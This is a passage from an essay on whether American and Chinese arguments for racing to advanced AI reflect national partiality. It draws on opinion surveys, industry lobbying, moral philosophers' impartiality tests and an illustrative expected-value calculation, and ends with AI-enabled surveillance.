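Both sides also find it hard to see how they look to each other. In parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024, Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer studied the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself and another takes this as preparation for attack. They found signs of this thinking in both publics. Asking people to take the other side's perspective could make matters worse when they felt that their identity or goals were under threat. Quek and Mark Bell also surveyed both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Reminding respondents that the dilemma was mutual, or that the two economies depended on each other, did little to reduce their sense of threat. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for American policymakers,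 Abbe (2026) likewise warns that perspective-taking and empathy carry risks as remedies for misperception.

The bias may also grow with power. The experiments in *The Damocles Delusion*, with American and Chinese respondents, indicate that feeling their own state is powerful leads people to rely more on gut feeling and to see greater threats. A survey of Russian elites and a large body of Cold War writing by American foreign policy elites supported the same conclusion, so the effect is not limited to the general public. This might help explain why Qian found that people in Washington always wanted a bigger lead over China. It would also mean that a country's fear of its rival is a poor guide to how far it should race.

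Other findings count against a simple story of national bias. *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* reports two preregistered American experiments that independently varied whether a foreign state violated human rights and whether it was an American ally. Respondents were more willing to support war against a violator, but whether the state was an ally made a negligible difference. This is evidence against bloc partiality, at least in attitudes to war. It is weaker evidence about national partiality, because the state was never the United States.

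Chinese respondents do not simply follow the national line either. *Call Me By Your Name* reports two survey experiments in China in which people who read about racial discrimination in the United States thought worse of America and better of China. But they also applied the same standard to their own country, becoming more supportive of policies to protect minorities in China and more likely to agree that minorities faced discrimination there. An earlier experiment by Bell and Quek (2018) found that the Chinese public was as reluctant as Western publics to use force against democracies. So even in an authoritarian state, people's judgements depend partly on the type of government, not only on nationality.

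### Carr, Niebuhr and Keller on why nations think well of themselves

The British historian E. H. Carr offered an explanation based on power in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He thought that a dominant group tends to identify itself with the whole community, and then to believe sincerely that whatever benefits the group benefits everyone. One of his examples was free trade, which suited nineteenth-century Britain because its industry was the strongest in the world. British writers recommended free trade as a universal good, but less powerful governments were less convinced of its benefits. Woodrow Wilson showed the same habit of mind in 1917, when he called American principles "the principles of mankind".

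On Carr's account, we would expect the leading power to speak for humanity and its challenger to speak of equality between states. This fits the American and Chinese texts on AI quite well, including Beijing's complaints about hegemony, and suggests that China would talk differently if it were ahead. But Carr's own record shows that this kind of suspicion can mislead. The first edition of his book spoke approvingly of the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and Carr cut the passage after the war. British politicians who warned about Germany were certainly defending British interests, but they were also right.

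In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that patriotism turns the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of nations. A soldier or taxpayer makes a real sacrifice for others, which gives the nation more power to pursue its own interests. Because decent people would be uncomfortable serving mere selfishness, governments claim to serve universal values as well. Niebuhr still thought some nations were worse than others. He supported the war against Nazi Germany and later the containment of the Soviet Union, while warning Americans against believing in their own innocence. Someone could likewise support an American lead in AI while distrusting American accounts of what it would be for.

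The philosopher Simon Keller made a more precise accusation in *Patriotism as Bad Faith* (2005). Keller argues that a patriot loves her country partly for qualities she believes it has, such as freedom or courage. But she did not choose it by comparing it with others, and she would not simply switch her loyalty if another country turned out to have more of these qualities. She therefore has a motive to keep believing that her country has them, and she interprets evidence accordingly. The belief would lose its force if she admitted where it came from, so she hides the motive from herself. Keller calls this bad faith. Love for a parent is different, because most people can love their parents without thinking them exceptional.

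Keller's critics reply that love of country need not work this way. Stephen Nathanson defends a moderate patriotism that keeps its loyalty within moral limits and leaves room for criticism. Eamonn Callan has argued that love can include a clear view of the beloved's faults, and that a patriot may feel ashamed of her country because she loves it. Many people have criticised their own governments out of patriotism, so bad faith seems not to be inevitable, but these replies don't show that it is rare. Keller's argument also depends on what patriots love about their countries. In surveys, Quek, Jiaqian Ni and Mengqiao Wang found that Americans' national pride rests largely on ideas, while Chinese pride tends to rest on material things. An American who is proud that her country stands for freedom has a motive to believe that an American lead would make the world freer, and a Chinese citizen who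 is proud of prosperity has a motive to believe that Chinese leadership would make other countries richer.

People also understand patriotism differently. In another pair of national surveys, most Chinese respondents and about a third of Americans understood it in terms that scholars would call nationalism, and these respondents tended to favour more hawkish foreign policies. So the bad faith that Keller describes is probably more dangerous in some patriots than in others.

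### What people in other countries think

People outside both countries lack the particular loyalties that worry Keller, so their opinions offer a partial check. In 2025 they trusted the United States more than China on AI, but they did not trust either very much. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and drew on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States, plus an American sample. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, well above the figures for the United States and China. Trust in people's own governments was slightly higher, at 55%, according to IT-Online, and ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

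These figures support premise 4 to some extent, because people with no vote in either country still ranked the United States ahead of China. But the gap between the two medians was ten percentage points, compared with 31 among Americans. Of the Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 13% trusted China. Americans may know more about both governments, or they may judge their own too favorably. They trusted the EU almost as much as their own country, though, at 43%.

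The 2025 question was about regulating AI, which is a different question from who should hold a decisive strategic advantage. People's general opinion of a country also influenced their answers. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, but only 12% of those with an unfavourable view did. This matters because opinion of the United States has since fallen sharply.

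Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. They found that China was more popular than the United States in most of these countries, and the United States was ahead in only six. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this was the first such result in about 20 years of Pew surveys. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%.

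The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the research firm Nira Data and the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, found a similar change. It covered 94,146 people in 98 countries between 19 March and 21 April (Aris, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*, 2026). On a scale from −100 to +100, the net view of the United States fell from +22 in 2024 to −16 in 2026. About half the sample, some 46,600 people, answered the questions about countries (Cyprus Mail, *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds*, 2026).

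| Question | United States | China | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust it to regulate AI effectively? | 37% | 27% | Pew Research Center, 25 countries, 2025 |
| Do you have a favourable view of it? | 36% | 46% | Schulman and colleagues, 20 countries, 2026 |
| Does its government respect its own people's personal freedoms? | 39% | 26% | Schulman and colleagues, 36 countries, 2026 |
| Does it interfere a great deal or a fair amount in other countries? | 75% | 45% | Schulman and colleagues, 17 middle-income countries, 2026 |
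| Does it take account of the interests of countries like yours? | 42% | 57% | Schulman and colleagues, 17 middle-income countries, 2026 |
| Net view of the country, from −100 to +100 | −16 | +7 | Democracy Perception Index, in Aris, 2026 |

The percentages in the table are medians across countries. People still tend to think that Americans are freer than Chinese citizens, which agrees with the regime-type argument about life inside the two countries. But people in middle-income countries rate China's conduct abroad better than America's. Opinions about conduct abroad bear more directly on how a dominant power would treat a Peruvian or a Nigerian, although how democracies actually behave abroad has to be judged from historical evidence, not polls. The American advantage on freedom is also shrinking. In Sweden, the share of people who thought that the American government respected its people's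 freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026, while the figure for China rose from 3% to 6%.

Opinions that move this fast are unlikely to be settled judgements about forms of government. Pew did its fieldwork while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The think tank CEIAS (*Poll*, 2026) attributes the shift more to disillusionment with America than to enthusiasm for China, and names tariffs among the causes. Confidence in either country's leader is low in many places, and Pew Research Center (2026) found continuing anxiety about China's treatment of its own people and about conflict with its neighbours. A defender of the regime-type argument can say that these surveys measure reactions to Donald Trump, whom American voters can replace, while Xi Jinping faces no election. This is a good reply if the winner of the race keeps its elections. An outsider might still worry that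 a democracy's foreign policy can change so much in two years.

People in third countries may also judge the United States and China by what each does for their own country. The United States is more popular than China in India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which all have reasons to fear Chinese power, and in Israel, a close US ally. China's largest lead is in Pakistan, its long-standing partner, where 90% of people view it favourably and 15% view the United States favourably. If people are judging this way, they are showing national partiality too, but adding up many countries' interests still comes closer to an impartial standard than considering only one country's.

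Pew's medians count each country once, so Sweden has as much weight as India, where the United States leads by 45% to 23%. An impartial standard would count each person equally, including people in China and Russia, which Pew did not survey.

### Surveys inside authoritarian states

The Democracy Perception Index includes China, where respondents gave their country's democratic life a net score of +14, while the French put theirs in the lowest tier. Arnaud Bertrand, a commentator quoted by Aris, says that fear cannot explain the Chinese score, because Russians, Belarusians and Kazakhs gave negative scores (−21, −9 and −31) under governments that people also call authoritarian. He concludes that the Chinese mean what they say.

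Bertrand's comparison shows that authoritarian rule doesn't automatically produce flattering answers, but people may have more to fear in some of these countries than in others. Researchers have tested for hidden opinions in China with list experiments. One group receives a list of harmless statements, and another receives the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Using this method, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg estimated in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese regime by about 25 percentage points. That would still leave considerable real support, but it undercuts Bertrand's further claim that every method confirms the official picture.

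Sincere answers can also mislead. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), the index's own report warns that favourable answers in countries with restricted media may reflect state-controlled information. The report measures people's perceptions and does not replace expert assessments of their rights. Its samples are limited too, since the Alliance of Democracies' *Global democracy poll shows US perception plummets around the world* (2025), which announced the previous year's edition, describes a poll of people with internet access. In poorer countries, these people tend to be younger and better off than the rest of the population.

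One result from the index suggests that citizens don't always side with their own government. On the dispute over Greenland, Americans leaned towards Greenland and Denmark by 12 points. People in 85 of the 98 countries agreed more with Greenland and Denmark, and people in only two sided with the United States.

### Who profits from the race story

Commercial interest is also a source of partiality. AI companies benefit when governments believe in a race, and some have spent heavily on promoting that belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this effort. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors when it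 questioned him over the misuse of Facebook users' data. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

Companies have also used the story to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements with a similar message. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. A newer political fund, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that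 it says would help China gain superiority.

The most telling evidence is that companies that start from the same premise favour different policies, each suited to their own business. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and calls export controls misguided. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers of AI models, wants tighter controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a vast expansion of computing and energy capacity. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may have invested this way because he believed his forecast. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down is also hard to explain as a way of selling more AI, though a slowdown that kept Chinese companies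 behind would still suit Anthropic.

Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also has interests of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the research groups that shaped American policy on chips. But besides discussing motives, its article gives evidence about China that readers can check. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI, and the latest five-year plan refers only cautiously to exploring paths towards it. The state has not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. This evidence weakens premise 3, that China is racing, regardless of Transformer's interests.

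A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but its profits aren't evidence of how often houses burn down. If China built a decisive lead in AI and used it to dominate other countries, the people who made money from warning about this would still have been right. Evidence of bias helps a reader decide how much to trust someone's judgement when she can't examine the reasons behind it. When she can, she should examine the reasons themselves, with checks that would expose a comparison tilted towards one side.

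Defenders of democracy can fairly point out that Americans discovered much of this bias themselves. American psychologists measured their country's double standards during the Cold War and published the results, and American journalists now write about lobbying by American companies. Chinese researchers have much less freedom to publish similar findings about their own government. An open society may therefore be as partial as a closed one but better able to correct its mistakes. The corrections have to reach decision-makers, though, and talk of a race with China still persuades them. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

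## How can a comparison be checked for impartiality?

Moral philosophers have long known that people judge their own case too kindly, and four of the corrections they have devised suit the regime-type argument. Adam Smith imagined a judge with no stake in the dispute. R. M. Hare asked the speaker to imagine being in the other side's position, John Harsanyi to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, and Charles Beitz, extending an idea of John Rawls, to imagine not knowing her own nationality. These checks can show whose losses a speaker has left out, but not what Beijing or Washington would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

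### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), compared moral judgement with eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of lawns, woods and distant mountains looked no bigger than the little window he wrote by. He could judge its real size only by imagining himself about equally far from the mountains and the objects in his room. Other people's interests look smaller with distance in the same way, and to compare them fairly with our own we have to look "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side.

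Smith's main example is an imagined earthquake that swallows all of China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, perhaps consider the effects on trade, and then sleep soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake. Yet the same man would be horrified at letting a hundred million people die to save the finger. Smith attributed this to reason and conscience, through which we recognize that each of us is only one of a multitude. He excused people for caring little about strangers whom they could neither help nor hurt, and compared concern for them to worrying about the world in the moon. That excuse does not apply to a country that builds AI capable of endangering everyone, because it could hurt those strangers.

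A simple way to apply Smith's check is to rewrite the argument for a reader in a third country, replacing "we" and "our adversary" with "country A" and "country B". Scott Bessent's warning then becomes "nothing else would matter if country B won", and the reader will ask to whom nothing else would matter. Smith also thought that nobody may injure another person to benefit himself, even if he would gain more than the other would lose. A spectator following this rule would object to a race that exposed Peruvians to catastrophe for the sake of Americans, however much the Americans gained, but she might accept one that exposed Peruvians to a small danger to protect them from a larger one.

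Smith doubted that the check would work between nations. He wrote that neutral countries are the only impartial spectators of a quarrel between two states, but are so far away that they are "almost quite out of sight". Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his anger, and he pleases them best by enraging the enemy. They admire the ambassador who dupes a foreign minister and take the fair-minded negotiator for a fool. Today, people in third countries such as Peru and Kenya do not vote for American senators or sit on the committees that advise China's leaders.

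Adam Smith's impartial spectator is imaginary, so she believes whatever the person imagining her believes. An American who has read only American accounts of China will probably picture a spectator who has read only those too. Smith's remedy was to talk to other people, and he thought that a stranger calms us more than a friend does. This is a reason to take polls in other countries seriously. Still, if the prize is dominance over all other states, the people polled are not neutral in Smith's sense, because they have a stake in who wins.

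### Hare's exchange of roles

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the word "ought" contains a check for impartiality. On his view, if I say that you ought to do something, I commit myself to the same judgement about every case with the same general features, whoever occupies each role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his best-known example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B may simply want to jail A, but if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to jail him, and he probably doesn't want that.

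The argument works even if B owes nothing, because he has to consider what he would want if he did. He must imagine having the other man's wishes as well as his position. In a passage quoted in *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare tells B to ignore which role he plays, "without disregarding the inclinations which people have in situations of this sort". To do what Hare had in mind, an American has to imagine being someone in Lima or Chengdu, with that person's hopes and fears. Imagining herself under Chinese dominance with all her American expectations is not enough.

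A moral case for racing therefore cannot depend on the name of a country. "America should race" is not a moral principle in Hare's sense, but "a democracy should race against an autocracy" could be one. A rule without names can still be partial, since it could single out the United States by favouring democracies with fifty states and a Pacific coast. Exchanging roles reveals the partiality, because an American would have to accept the same rule in a world where the other side had the fifty states.

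Suppose a Chinese official sincerely believes that his system is better for humanity. He points to decades of rising incomes and to what he sees as the disorder of American politics, and concludes that China must reach advanced AI first. An American has to accept his argument if her principle is that a state should race when it *believes* its system to be better. Both states then race, and on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores, both do worse than if both had held back. If her principle is that a state should race when its system *is* better, she can consistently reject his argument, but her sincerity counts for no more than his. She has to point to evidence that he could in principle check, such as the treatment of people in Xinjiang, or the fact that Americans can vote out a president and the Chinese cannot vote out Xi Jinping.

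Even the second principle can be dangerous to follow, because governments act on what they believe and each side would apply the principle in its own favour. An American who had grown up in Beijing, reading the newspapers available there, might well apply it on China's behalf. This is a reason to prefer rules that produce tolerable results when people are mistaken about who has the better system, though it does not make the two systems equally good.

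The American faces a harder test if she asks whether she would accept the argument with another democracy in the lead. Suppose Indian laboratories were two years ahead of everyone else, and India made the offer Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make, so that the United States would have to give up its own projects in return for shared benefits and a promise of peace. If she would agree because India is a democracy, her case for racing rests on regime type. But she might object that Americans have no vote in India, that Indian courts would not protect them, and that a future Indian government could break the promise. A Peruvian could make the same objections to American dominance, and the American would need to answer them.

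People with strong enough convictions can pass Hare's test while leaving others badly off. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes an extreme case, a Nazi so committed to his cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish. A far more sympathetic example is an American who would rather risk human extinction than let a dictatorship dominate the world, and who says she would think the same if she were Peruvian. She is not favouring herself, but most Peruvians may not share her priorities, and they would face the same risk.

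In a public lecture in New Zealand, which a local newspaper reported in 1966 as *Ideas Endangering Peace*, Hare distinguished the nationalist, who pursues his country's interests with complete disregard for those of others, from the fanatic, who pursues an ideal at the expense of every other interest, even his own. He thought argument could easily defeat pure nationalism, but that the two often mix in ways ordinary people cannot separate. The case for racing can also mix national interest with an ideal, even when its supporters are neither nationalists nor fanatics in his sense. A speaker can appeal to democracy when asked why outsiders should bear the risk, and to American security when asked why democracy requires *American* control, so a listener has to ask both questions together.

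Hare later tried to close this gap. In the version of his theory he completed in 1981, an ideal is one more preference, and its moral weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. On this view, letting your own ideal override other people's stronger or more widespread preferences is a kind of egoism. The woman who prefers extinction to tyranny would have to count the preferences of everyone who disagrees with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers doubted that the meaning of "ought" could establish so much, since the result is a complete utilitarian theory. Their doubt is reasonable, but people who reject the theory can still use the exchange of roles to test their consistency.

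### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

While Hare's reader has to imagine one role after another, John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, combined all the roles in a single gamble. You choose between two states of the world without knowing who you will be, and you have an equal chance of being each person in the one you choose. You would judge each life by the tastes of the person living it, and prefer the world that gave you the better prospect on average. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) recalled using this idea in the 1950s, before Rawls published his own version. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that a rational impersonal judgement must rank societies by the arithmetical mean of everyone's utility, a measure of how well each person's preferences are met.

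Someone who took this gamble today would have an almost 80% chance of being neither American nor Chinese, so she would want to know how each country would treat everyone else before agreeing to a race.

Nobody in the gamble could turn out to be a state. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that Harsanyi's approach makes moral evaluation depend only on individuals and leaves out what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The Trump administration's goal of "unquestioned" dominance and China's aim of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation therefore matter only to the extent that they make people's lives better or worse. The theorem discussed there also includes a rule, which needs no averaging, that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. So if Americans, Chinese and everyone else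 would have better prospects with both governments holding back, no one could defend mutual racing as the better outcome, although each government might still fear holding back alone.

Harsanyi's critics have attacked most parts of this argument. *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* lists the main targets, including the equal probabilities and the assumption that everyone who tried the exercise would compare lives in the same way. The second matters more here, because the gamble corrects how many people a speaker counts but not her guesses about them. An American lawyer and a Chinese engineer could both imagine being a Nigerian in 2050, give her the same weight, and still disagree about whether she would be better off under Chinese or American dominance.

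The assumption of equal chances is also disputed. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory gives extra weight to the worse off but keeps a version of Harsanyi's assumption. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a paper accepted for publication in October 2024, criticises her theory and calls the assumption untenable. Taking an average also lets modest gains for billions outweigh a terrible loss for a small minority. A person who might turn out to be a Uyghur under permanent surveillance could reasonably want more protection than an average gives her.

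### Rawls's veil of ignorance, extended to nationality

Rawls, a political philosopher, wanted to give such people more protection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which basic institutions people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, wealth or talents. They could not assume they had an equal chance of being anyone, because he saw no objective grounds for that assumption. He argued that they would judge institutions by the position of the worst-off members of society, a cautious rule called maximin.

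Rawls applied this agreement within a single state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, his critics thought this inconsistent because nobody chooses which state to be born in, so membership is as morally arbitrary as inherited wealth. The American political theorist Charles Beitz extended the principles across borders in a 1975 article and later in a book. He was writing about the distribution of wealth, but the same step works for AI. People behind the extended veil know that some of them will live in the country that wins the race, some in the country that loses and most in neither, and they have to agree on rules before they find out which group they are in.

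Maximin, which judges a policy by the worst thing that could happen under it, however unlikely, gives strange answers about racing. If racing could lead to extinction and holding back could not, maximin would forbid a race that added one chance in a billion of extinction, whatever the danger from dictators. If holding back also left some chance of extinction, as it surely does, the worst outcome would be the same under both policies and maximin would not favour either. Harsanyi made a similar complaint with the example of a New Yorker offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Because the flight might crash, under maximin she should take the dull job, however safe the plane is.

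A defender of Rawls can answer that he recommended maximin only in special conditions, including that people have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. The traveller can look up the accident rate of airlines, but there is no record of past races to superintelligence. Rawls was also choosing basic institutions, which last for generations, rather than single policies. His method may therefore be better for judging the terms on which anyone could lead than for deciding whether to race. People who didn't know their nationality would probably want basic liberties protected everywhere, which counts heavily against the Chinese system of surveillance. They would also want some way to hold the leading state to its promises, whichever state it was, and neither Aschenbrenner's offer nor Amodei's coalition gives outsiders much ability to do that.

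Some philosophers reject extending the veil of ignorance to the whole world. In *Political Membership in the Contractarian Defense of Cosmopolitanism*, Ypi denies that political communities are arbitrary for global justice, and argues that Beitz and others change the premises of the social contract in unwarranted and unnecessary ways. Rawls, too, later put representatives of whole peoples behind the veil instead of individuals. That would give Iceland as much of a voice as India, and dissidents would depend on whoever represented their people. But Ypi's objection is mainly about sharing wealth. Someone might think that Norwegians owe Malawians no share of their oil money, but still may not expose Malawians to a catastrophe without considering them.

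The idea of a Rawlsian case for American leadership also appears in *AI Cold War with China?*, a paper by Xue and Guo, a student at a Californian school and a co-author at Stanford University. They argue that open debate about AI ethics gives the United States an advantage over China, and they call their perspective "potentially Rawlsian". They use Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks support the same rules for their own reasons, rather than his veil of ignorance. In their version, only Americans take part in the consensus.

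Xue and Guo's evidence looks different to a reader who imagines not knowing her nationality. In 2018, about 4,500 Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to improve the targeting of drones, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Xue and Guo contrast this with China, where workers have no independent unions and rarely strike. This difference is real and would matter to anyone who might turn out to be a Chinese worker. But another American company, Palantir, took over the contract, and Google later returned to military work. Xue and Guo find this reassuring because it shows that free speech did not stop companies from serving the Defense Department. Someone who might turn out to live where the drones operate would want to know whether the protest made her any safer.

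Their paper also gives little support to racing. They think America should not build a system if it has to abandon ethics to do so, and they warn against a "disastrous race to the bottom". They could make the argument properly Rawlsian by including people from China and everywhere else in the consensus. They quote a starting point from the RAND analyst Benjamin Boudreaux, who observes that authoritarian governments also do not want uncontrollable AI systems that could destabilise their regimes. An overlapping consensus on that would support shared limits more readily than it would support an American advantage.

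### A formula for the comparison

A short calculation can express the gamble in which you could turn out to be anyone. It generalises the earlier example of the American and the Peruvian who faced the same race, and it uses three quantities.

- *c* is the number of percentage points that racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe for everyone.
- *a* is the number of percentage points that racing removes from the chance of authoritarian dominance.
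- *H* is what a person would lose from authoritarian dominance, as a share of what she would lose from the catastrophe.

Count the loss from the catastrophe as 1. Racing then costs a person *c* × 1 in expected terms and saves her *a* × *H*. It is a good bet for her if *c* is smaller than *a* × *H*, or in other words if ***c*/*a* is below *H***. For a group, replace *H* with its weighted average:

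average *H* = sum of (share × weight × *H*) ÷ sum of (share × weight)

A group's share is its fraction of the world's population, and its weight is how much the person judging cares about its members. An impartial judge gives every person a weight of 1. A completely partial judge gives her fellow citizens a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and most people would fall somewhere in between.

As in the Peruvian's case, *H* measures the difference from what would happen otherwise. It can be negative for people who would do better under the authoritarian state, such as its officials or the leaders it supports abroad.

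The formula assumes that *c* and *a* are both positive, which some people on each side dispute. If a secure lead bought enough time for safety work to make *c* negative, racing would be worth it by any standard that treats authoritarian dominance as a loss. If racing provoked the rival enough to make authoritarian dominance *more* likely, *a* would be negative and even Americans would have no reason to race.

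### A worked example

All the values of *H* below are invented, and the population shares are rough. The home country resembles the United States and the rival resembles China.

| Group | Share of world population | *H* | Share × *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own citizens | 4% | 0.8 | 0.032 |
| Allies | 12% | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| Citizens of the rival | 17% | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| Everyone else | 67% | 0.2 | 0.134 |
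| Whole world | 100% | | 0.255 |

The democracy's own citizens have a high *H* because they would lose self-government. The rival's citizens have a low *H* because they already live under the regime, and its dominance abroad would change their lives less. Suppose racing raises the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points and lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance by ten, so that *c*/*a* is 0.4.

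| Who counts | Average *H* | Does racing pass at 0.4? | Most added risk worth accepting to remove ten points of authoritarian dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own citizens only | 0.80 | Yes | 8 points |
| Own citizens and allies | 0.65 | Yes | 6.5 points |
| Everyone equally | about 0.26 | No | about 2.6 points |

Three people could agree on every fact in the first table and still disagree about racing, depending on whom they count. Racing would pass all three standards if *c*/*a* were 0.2, as in the earlier example, and would fail even the own-citizens standard if it were 0.9. National partiality changes the answer only when *c*/*a* is between about 0.26 and 0.8, but that range is wide, and nobody can estimate these risks precisely enough to rule it out.

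To favour racing at 0.4, a judge would have to count each fellow citizen as heavily as about ten foreigners. If her fellow citizens have a weight of *w* and everyone else has a weight of 1, the average *H* is (0.032*w* + 0.223) ÷ (0.04*w* + 0.96), which reaches 0.4 when *w* is about 10. If she gave the extra weight to allies as well, each member of the bloc would need to count for between four and five outsiders. Many people would accept some extra weight for compatriots, but whether they may apply it to dangers they impose on others is a separate moral question.

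Racing could pass under the same impartial weights if the facts were different. If *H* were 0.7 for everyone, the average would be 0.7 and racing would pass easily, so a supporter who believes this can defend her view without national partiality. Racing would also pass if only the last group's *H* rose above about 0.42. That group is two thirds of the world, so each rise of 0.1 in its *H* adds 0.067 to the average, while the same rise for the country's own citizens adds 0.004. Describing Americans' losses in more detail therefore hardly affects the impartial sum. The dispute is about outsiders' losses, which depend on which harms of authoritarian control would spread across borders and on how a dominant democracy would treat people who cannot vote in it.

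The figure for the rival's citizens is somewhat suspect because it depends on whose opinion of their lives counts. Chinese respondents rate their country's democratic life fairly well, though under censorship and some pressure. Hare faced the same problem and leaned towards the preferences people would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. Using those preferences could make *H* much higher for Chinese citizens, but it would also let a foreigner decide what they would want if they knew better. The choice makes little difference in this example, because raising their *H* from 0.1 to 0.6 lifts the world average only to 0.34, so racing still fails at 0.4.

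The calculation treats the catastrophe as equally bad for everyone, and it adds up gains and losses across people, which Smith's rule against injuring others would sometimes forbid. Rawls would have paid more attention to the worst-off people in the table, who might already be living under surveillance. Someone who accepts either objection can still start with the average and then ask who bears the losses.

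### Counting future people

The sums so far cover only people alive today. A race could also affect people who live later, and there may be many more of them. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that ten people will be born for each person alive now unless the catastrophe prevents it. The answer then depends mostly on how much of the future the catastrophe would destroy and how close the authoritarian regime would come to entrenchment, meaning that it is so secure that nobody could remove or reform it. The first table includes neither factor.

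| Case | Loss per future person from the catastrophe | Loss per future person from authoritarian dominance | Racing passes if *c*/*a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, against a permanent regime | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Extinction, against a regime that falls within a few generations | 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| A disaster from which humanity recovers, against a permanent regime | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

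In the first case, racing passes the impartial standard at 0.4, although it failed when only living people counted. In the second, it fails by a wide margin, because a temporary dictatorship harms few future people while extinction prevents all their lives. In the third, racing would be worth it even if it added two and a half points of catastrophe for every point of authoritarian dominance it removed. So a person who cares about future generations needs a view about entrenchment and extinction before she can tell whether that concern favors racing.

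The first two cases also assume that people who are never born lose something, which many philosophers deny. On their view, extinction is a loss only to the people alive when it happens, so it no longer outweighs a long dictatorship, and the argument for racing becomes stronger. But the dictatorship would also affect who met whom and which children were born, so on the same view it is hard to identify any future people it would make worse off.

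## Which harms of authoritarian control would fall on people everywhere?

In the worked example, whether racing met the impartial standard depended mainly on how much outsiders would lose from authoritarian dominance. People who expect them to lose a great deal usually give one or more of four reasons. AI could make a dictatorship impossible to remove. The dictatorship's methods of repression could spread to other countries. A closed society could be slower to notice its own mistakes. Its laboratories could also be more likely to lose control of the AI systems they build. A Peruvian or a Chinese citizen could accept any of these reasons, because none of them depends on being American. Each reason needs evidence that the harm would be severe and that racing would prevent it.

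### Repression without human enforcers

Dictators have always needed many people to read letters, follow suspects and fire on crowds, and sometimes those people refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Anthropic argues that this dependence on human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

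Governments already use AI for much of their surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million, and they still collected more than they could read. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has greatly cut the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. The data also feeds predictive policing, which lets a government act against people before they have done anything. Language models could also search everyone's messages for signs of dissent. If governments could later replace riot police with drones or robots, there would be no officer to refuse an order to shoot. And if machines produced most of a country's wealth, its rulers would depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and would have less reason to keep them healthy or content.

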